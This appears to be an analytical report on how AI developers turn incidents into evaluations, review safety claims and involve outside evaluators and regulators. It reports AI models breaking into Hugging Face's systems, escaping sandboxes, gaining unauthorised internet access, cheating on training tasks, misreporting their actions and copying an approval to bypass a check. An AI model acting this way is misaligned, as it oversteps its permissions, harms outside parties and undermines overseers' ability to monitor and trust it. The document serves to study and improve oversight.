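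Anthropic had already frozen all changes to its training environments for about a month in April. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and reinstated each one only after fixing it. The review had gaps because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. According to InfoCom, a Greek technology publication, Anthropic said it had also decided, independently of any safety incidents, to delay the initial training of new models by six weeks.

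### How an incident becomes a lasting test

Suppose pharmacy staff ask the AI assistant to renew 40 prescriptions before closing. One prescription needs a pharmacist's approval, but the approval page is down, so the assistant copies an old approval and renews it.

The developer first recreates the conditions. It needs the same system prompt, prescriptions and broken page, as well as the preceding work, because the assistant may have forgotten an instruction from two hours earlier. Simulated tools can replace the ordering system so that no real order goes out.

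Next, the developer checks that the old model fails the test. If the assistant from the incident copies an approval in 15 of 50 runs, the test can detect an improvement. If it never copies one, the reconstruction may lack whatever caused the failure, or the failure may be rare. A model that fails 2% of the time has a 36% chance of passing all 50 runs. The developer could then do more runs or look for conditions that make the failure more common.

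To check a set of simulations, Anthropic deliberately trained a model to behave badly, using 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. It then tested this model in scenarios that drew on the summer's incidents, with another model simulating all the tools. The trained model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree.

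The comparison with the model before training is good evidence that learning to cheat can cause wider misbehaviour. It also shows that the simulations can distinguish a very bad model from a better one. It is less clear whether they would detect a small problem in an ordinary model. The most direct check would be to run the models from the real incidents in the simulations. If those models behaved well, the simulations would probably be missing something important.

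The developer should then vary the conditions to find out which ones matter. In the pharmacy's test, the deadline could be minutes or days away, and the approval could be missing because the pharmacist refused it. Some versions should contain a valid approval, because otherwise an assistant that never renews anything would pass.

OpenAI's other July incident suggests that evaluations should include tasks the model cannot complete. During a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym, the company's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks before the incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the models discussed with each other without permission came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to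 come up in these discussions as a solved one. This doesn't prove that impossibility caused the break-in, since the unsolved tasks may differ in other ways. A developer could test the idea by giving models solvable and unsolvable versions of the same task.

Finally, the developer holds some cases back from training, preferably a whole group, such as tasks in which the assistant lacks permission to issue a refund. Choosing cases at random from many near-copies would not help much, because an assistant that learned never to copy a prescription approval would pass those too. If training cuts the failure rate from 30% to 2% on prescriptions but only from 30% to 25% on refunds, the assistant has learned a rule about prescriptions and little about permission in general. OpenAI does not report whether it held back any cases when it improved its long-horizon model.

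### Why these tests favour failures already seen

An incident can test a developer's safety standards only if someone notices it. OpenAI's model published its results on a public site and told a user that it was bypassing a check, so its misbehaviour was easy to see. thezvi observes that models mostly seem to leave their sandboxes to report a finished task, and that an escape made for another reason might go unnoticed.

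Suppose loud and quiet failures each happen 100 times a month, and the developer notices 90 of the loud ones but only 10 of the quiet ones. It builds tests mainly from the loud failures and reduces those failures by 90%, while the quiet ones continue at the same rate. The number of failures it notices falls by 81%, from 100 to 19, but the actual number falls by only 45%, from 200 to 110. A developer can reduce this error by checking a random sample of sessions for quiet failures, including sessions that nobody complained about.

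Fixing a known weakness can also leave others open. In August 2026 OpenAI described new controls to keep its research systems off the internet, and warned that future incidents might not resemble the one at Hugging Face. On 20 September a research model in training gained limited internet access through a different weakness. According to ITHome, a Chinese technology site, OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

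### Internal use can harm other people

A developer that learns from internal incidents has to let some incidents happen. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argued that this can put outsiders at risk. Thieves could steal a model before its release, employees could misuse it, and the model could itself take harmful actions. Tests just before public release come too late for all three. METR therefore asked companies to test for dangerous capabilities at least before widespread internal use, to monitor that use, and to disclose how they manage the risk.

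The Hugging Face incident supports much of this warning. OpenAI was testing the models involved internally, without the safeguards it applies to customers' models, and one of them was never meant for release. The models broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained a limited amount of private data. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing who was responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models had carried it out. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares such an event to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were not passengers.

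OpenAI defends internal use by arguing that evaluations can never match real conditions perfectly, so a company should start with limited, monitored access and be ready to stop. The long-horizon case partly supports this argument, because a wider release would have exposed many more people to the same model. Limited access and simulated tools can both reduce the harm from learning from internal use, in different ways.

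Limiting the number of users helps only if it also limits what the model can reach. If only five pharmacists try the new assistant but it can change the prescriptions of all 200,000 customers, a single bad session could affect any of them. In the long-horizon case, OpenAI closed the public submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it. Nobody was hurt, but if the model had published customers' medical records, closing the page would not have made them private again.

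Simulated tools give much better protection, since an order to an imaginary pharmacy can't reach a real patient. They are the right place to begin, and Anthropic's experiment shows that developers can study quite extreme behaviour this way. But they can't replace all other tests. The models in the Hugging Face incident exploited previously unknown flaws in real software, and developers can't rely on a simulator to reproduce a flaw nobody knows about. Simulation also doesn't protect a model from theft.

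The defence is therefore convincing for tests in which every tool is simulated, but much less so for employees' everyday work, which requires real tools. For that work, the developer needs to limit the model's permissions and be able to stop it quickly. By November 2026 OpenAI had decided that it should train its most advanced models without live internet access, and it was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools. ITHome reports that a central control can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is fast enough to interrupt an attack lasting days, but the 35 seconds start only once a person or program has noticed the problem and given the order.

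Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports a broader criticism from David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI until autumn 2026. He says the company guarantees failures by reacting to problems only as they emerge, and that it should learn from fields such as aviation and nuclear engineering. The comparison supports building several independent protections before the first serious incident, but it doesn't show that a developer could avoid incidents altogether, since, as the article notes, those fields also learned from accidents. Anthropic acknowledges that it had been relying largely on one protection, the configuration of the test environment.

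### From incidents to written policy

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to document the safety of any advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that these documents should ideally be safety cases, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still writing the framework.

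According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team must look for flaws in the argument and write a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Each senior reviewer, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the run. After a serious incident, researchers should investigate the cause by repeating parts of the training or the task with one thing changed. OpenAI would then publish the findings.

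Some of OpenAI's new guidelines correspond to mistakes it made in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several early signs. One team had seen models communicating and reaching the internet without permission in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how serious it was. Under the guidelines, a training run should pause automatically if nobody answers a priority alert in time.

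The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public deployment. This is a gap because OpenAI found its problems through internal use. A model could satisfy the guidelines and still behave like the long-horizon model once employees gave it real work, so OpenAI's separate review before internal deployment has to cover that risk.

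A safety case also holds only for the conditions it describes. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that engineers argue for a system's safety in a defined environment and doubts that their methods carry over easily to advanced AI. If a safety case assumes that a model stays in its sandbox, the case no longer applies once the model leaves.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) objects more strongly, arguing that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Companies under pressure to continue would then get weak arguments approved. He is criticising a scheme in which outside auditors approve deployments, but the objection applies at least as much when the reviewers work for the company.

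A contradiction between internal use and the evaluations is a good reason not to treat an approved safety case as proof. The document can still help if it contains claims that later events could refute. For example, an incident like the one in September would disprove a claim that no training task can reach the live internet. The guidelines call for a plan to pause all affected runs when such a problem comes to light. For this to work, the company has to decide what counts as an incident. thezvi argues in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that attempts blocked by a safeguard should count. Otherwise, a model could try to escape every day and have no recorded incidents until a safeguard failed.

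Internal testing also led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra that month. The Wall Street Journal, as cited by thezvi, reported that the model was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and more often went beyond what users had authorised. The second problem is similar to the long-horizon model's.

### Which changes have evidence behind them?

Besides the replay of the long-horizon tasks, OpenAI has published two results for its safeguards. After the Hugging Face incident, it built an evaluation of how often a model working on ExploitGym attacks computer systems it should leave alone. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software. OpenAI does not give the rates, and "could" suggests the fall was smaller in some cases. The result is encouraging for customers, but the incident happened in a test without ChatGPT's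 system prompt or software, so the result is little evidence about the risk from such tests.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But the company already knew about the incident, and for its investigation it had used hindsight to make its monitor better at finding this kind of behaviour. An alert about an attack that nobody had studied beforehand would be much stronger evidence. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it watches.

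Anthropic's experiment with 80 flawed environments supports its decision to remove such environments, but the company has not shown that incidents became rarer afterwards. It has published no detection or false-alarm rates for its new classifiers, and no results for the practices it asks of outside testers. OpenAI likewise announced its dissenting reports, vetoes and automatic pauses without giving evidence of their effect. Either company could test its alerts by planting simulated escape attempts in ordinary runs and recording how many the monitor detects and how long staff take to respond.

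## What do regulators and outside reviewers need before they can rely on a developer's results?

Even if OpenAI or Anthropic ran such a test of its alerts and published the result, outsiders would have to take the company's word for it. The best evidence about a model's behaviour in use comes from private conversations and internal logs. The company that holds them also chooses what to measure, which limit to apply and what to publish, and it earns money when the model passes.

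This conflict of interest can distort results without anyone lying. Suppose the pharmacy's developer counts dangerous answers in three defensible ways. It finds 24 per 100,000 in all traffic, 18 if it leaves out languages its grader handles badly, and 13 if it also leaves out answers its pharmacists disagreed about. If the limit is 20, the assistant fails by the first count and passes by the other two. If the developer publishes only the 13, its report can be accurate, but readers won't learn that the assistant failed by another defensible count.

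### Scores without an argument

A critic of AI companies' safety reports argued in 2025 that the published test results mostly did not support the companies' claims. For example, OpenAI reported four tests of its o3 model's biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did so well on one that OpenAI called the test nearly saturated, and it matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were close to its high-risk threshold but had not crossed it. It did not explain how the scores led to that conclusion or which scores would have changed it.

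The critic also thought that companies often failed to get the best performance out of their models, which makes the models look less dangerous than they are. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, but the score was about 0.72 after the company allowed the model several attempts. Someone using the model for real work could usually try more than once, so the first score alone would have misled readers.

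One reply in defense of very demanding thresholds was that typical tests require little long-term memory, so a model could score highly and still be of limited use in a real project. That may be right, but a company that holds this view must say so in its report and state what result would count as dangerous. These examples come from models that are now more than a year old. Anthropic has since published longer risk reports that give outsiders an argument to check as well as scores.

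### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders who cannot see private traffic can replay public conversations, such as those in WildChat, whose users agreed to the release of their chats in return for free access to OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 WildChat conversations for each of three models, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and had the model write a new final reply to each conversation. They compared the resulting failure rates with those in real use. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations.

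With estimates off by a factor of 2.44, an estimate of 15 dangerous answers per 100,000 could mean a true rate between 6 and 37, so an outsider could not check the pharmacy's limit this way. Using WildChat to predict which of two models would do better was also only moderately accurate, averaging 63.9%, compared with 50% for guessing.

OpenAI's graders normally read the model's reasoning when they look for misaligned behaviour, and outsiders usually can't. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error in these categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the analysis to five models and found a rise from 3.6 to 4.0. The error rose much more for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled. This makes sense, because a grader needs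 evidence that the model was unsure before it can fault the reply for sounding certain.

Public conversations are a poor substitute for a developer's own deployment data when models use tools. In the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate most with agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting completed work, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, and in one sample about two thirds had at most two user messages. An outsider could use such data to check the pharmacy assistant's advice but would struggle to check the orders it places.

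Even these results probably overstate the method's accuracy. OpenAI generated the replies with its full production safety software, used its own graders, and knew the real rates. A university researcher would have to use the API, which can behave differently from the product, and would not know the real rates. WildChat also comes from people talking to OpenAI's models, so the error could be larger for Claude or Gemini. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that companies check public datasets against their private data and publish how well they match. This seems a modest request, since companies would not have to release any private conversations.

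Comparing companies may be a more promising use. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies respond to 10,000 WildChat prompts, then used GPT-5.4 to check each reply for anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that audits models in simulated scenarios. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order.

The judge was an OpenAI model, and Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that it may have favoured OpenAI's models. They got almost the same ranking with o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. The agreement with a competitor's tool is better evidence against a large bias than the o3 result. It does not show that either ranking captures rare and serious misbehaviour, because both may mainly reflect common faults, such as making things up or following harmful instructions too readily.

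### Competitors testing each other

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards to allow the tests and published their results in August.

In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) reported that in Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to cooperate with misuse. When a system prompt encouraged it, they gave detailed help with simulated requests for drug recipes and plans for terrorist attacks. OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's reasoning models and refused up to 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy.

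Anthropic published a result favorable to a competitor, which suggests that the exercise was more than marketing. Competitors also have the expertise to build difficult scenarios and may think of some that the developer missed.

But each company's tests reflect the weaknesses of its own models. One OpenAI test used prompts from people who had attacked particular OpenAI models, so Claude unsurprisingly did well. In one jailbreak scenario, the Claude models did about as well as o3 once OpenAI accounted for its automatic grader's mistakes. Bowman and colleagues warn that their automated auditor's absolute scores are meaningless because they depend heavily on what the auditor looked for with a "fairly arbitrary" set of 250 starting prompts.

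The exercise also left out most deployment conditions. Both companies tested through the API, without the instructions and filters of the finished products. Anthropic also could not use tests that rely on the models' private reasoning. OpenAI cautioned that the results do not directly represent real-world misbehaviour. The models were already public, so the findings could not affect the decision to release them.

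A competitor also has mixed motives, since it could exaggerate faults to win customers or overlook them in the hope of equally gentle treatment. And companies are unlikely to show a competitor the traffic and logs that a reviewer would need to check a limit like the pharmacy's. Such exchanges are better suited to finding gaps in a company's tests.

### Review with confidential access

Developers can share more with reviewers who are not competitors. In February 2026, Anthropic gave METR the full text of its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, meaning that it acts on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic also shared a draft of its internal review of the report and answered more than two dozen questions from METR.

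METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible, but considers several of the arguments for that conclusion weaker than the conclusion itself. For example, Anthropic reported that none of 16 surveyed employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Five of them had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

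Anthropic's private answers to METR reduced some of its concerns but increased one. Anthropic told METR that a scan of its training environments for rewards that encourage a model to seek power had failed on 4% of them. People did a basic check of those environments and found nothing more worrying, which largely satisfied METR. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in a test of covert sabotage and said the model was probably less capable of it than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected mistakes.

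METR remained uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR suspected the model could recognise artificial scenarios, and knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. In METR's own work, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs on one set of long programming tasks.

METR says it would have been less confident in its overall conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is sensible reasoning about a released model, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a release would not have that evidence.

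Anthropic revised its report in response to the review, and METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. But METR's special access consisted mainly of documents and answers to its questions, so it still relied on Anthropic's account of many measurements. With the same kind of access, an auditor of the pharmacy assistant could find a flaw in the developer's argument but could not tell if a batch of conversations was missing from the data.

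Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the review. It did not use the veto, and the only redaction was one minor point that METR rephrased to reveal less about the model's training. Still, a veto makes a series of published reviews harder to interpret. If seven of ten reviews are favourable and the company blocks two of the others, the public sees seven favourable reviews out of eight. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so that people would notice if none appeared.

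OpenAI had similar power over METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that June. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning and to a version without the usual restrictions. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about the results.

### Evaluators inside the company

Some evaluators want to work inside the companies, with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on procedures, such as whether a company's monitoring covers every place it uses a model. The gap in Anthropic's biological filters was this kind of failure.

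In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let in evaluators of this kind, and both companies publicly promised them editorial independence. But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the companies' negotiations with evaluators said that, as of 5 October, both were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies' worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to competitors is legitimate, but the same information can be important for judging a model's risk.

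Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before have control over their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. OpenAI's stated rule is better for readers than Anthropic's rule for new evaluators, because it lets evaluators tell them that something is missing.

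Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Evaluators had published an open letter opposing this kind of tie. Businesses also pay their financial auditors, but those auditors must follow legal independence rules, and AI evaluators have no comparable standard. Accenture may do careful work, but a reader can't tell whether it would risk a valuable partnership by reporting a bad result.

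On 15 October, Anthropic announced a more independent arrangement. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Their terms, as described by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are narrower than the pledge:

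| Organisation | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second assessment, of monitoring, still awaits agreement on its scope |
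| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

thezvi welcomes the agreements but points out that the evaluators cannot read OpenAI's Slack messages and may talk only to certain employees. He also notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That is a serious omission for anyone who wants to know whether the company's standards work, because even an excellent test of a model cannot reveal that staff skipped a required review.

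Apollo's terms deal well with disputes over confidential information. OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions.

This arrangement still depends on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three of them for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the three believe this was over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to tell an evaluator about a problem. A written guarantee that staff may speak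 to evaluators without punishment would help.

We should learn more from the first results of these assessments than from the announcements. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators take a developer's specific safety claims and try to verify or refute them. It warns that the scheme may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. That influence is the hardest of these to observe from outside, because a company could publish a critical report in full and change nothing. The company should therefore also have to publish what it changed in response, or why it made no changes.

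### Voluntary guidance and binding law

These pledges are voluntary, and no regulator enforces them. The White House accord that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed in September is also voluntary. It encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator".

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary, recommends that organisations demonstrate a system's performance for "conditions similar to deployment setting(s)". NIST's 2026 draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations creates no duty either. It may lead to better benchmark reports, but it cannot make a benchmark score a measure of how often a product fails.

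The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with methods "reflecting the state of the art". Companies can show that they comply by following the accompanying Code of Practice, which is voluntary. The Code calls for evaluations to have internal validity (the test correctly measured what happened in it), external validity (the results hold outside the test) and reproducibility. Signatories should therefore have to explain why their test scores hold in use, as well as report them.

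California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", and the developer must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of that risk. Covering internal use matters because OpenAI's long-horizon model caused trouble before any customer could use it. But the law leaves the thresholds and methods largely to the developer and does not require an outside audit.

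The value of Illinois's audit requirement, which starts in 2028, will depend on what the auditors check. If the pharmacy's developer writes a weak rule and follows it exactly, auditors who check only compliance will find nothing wrong. To learn whether the rule works, auditors need to draw a random sample of the traffic themselves, without the developer's help.

The auditor could also test the developer's grader with little effort. Suppose the developer claims that its grader catches 80% of dangerous answers. The auditor could have its own pharmacists write 100 dangerous answers and mix them into the next batch. If the grader catches only 60, the claim is almost certainly wrong for answers of this kind, and the developer has probably been underestimating its failure rate.

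### What a published result should contain

With the following information, an outsider could judge a result like the pharmacy's without reading a single private conversation:

- **Traffic covered and excluded.** The developer should give the share of traffic it left out as well as the type, and describe the model version, system prompt, tools and safeguards. If the measured rate is 10 per 100,000 but the excluded tenth of the traffic fails 50 times per 100,000, the true rate is 14.
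- **Grader accuracy.** Readers need the sensitivity and specificity, the number of answers that experts labelled, and how often the experts agreed with each other. It is not enough to say that the company validated its grader.
- **Uncertainty.** The report should give the numbers of answers, customers and failures, so that readers can calculate the margin of error themselves.
- **Limits set in advance.** The developer should file its definition of failure, its limit and its planned analysis with a regulator or a public registry before the test. It should then report every outcome it filed, including those that missed the limit.
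- **Terms of any outside review.** These include who paid, what the reviewers could see, what they asked for and did not get, and who could change or block their report.
- **Forecasts compared with outcomes.** The developer should publish its forecast before release and the real rate afterwards, measured with the same grader. If it has to change the grader in between, it should grade one sample with both versions, so that readers can tell a safer model from a more lenient grader.
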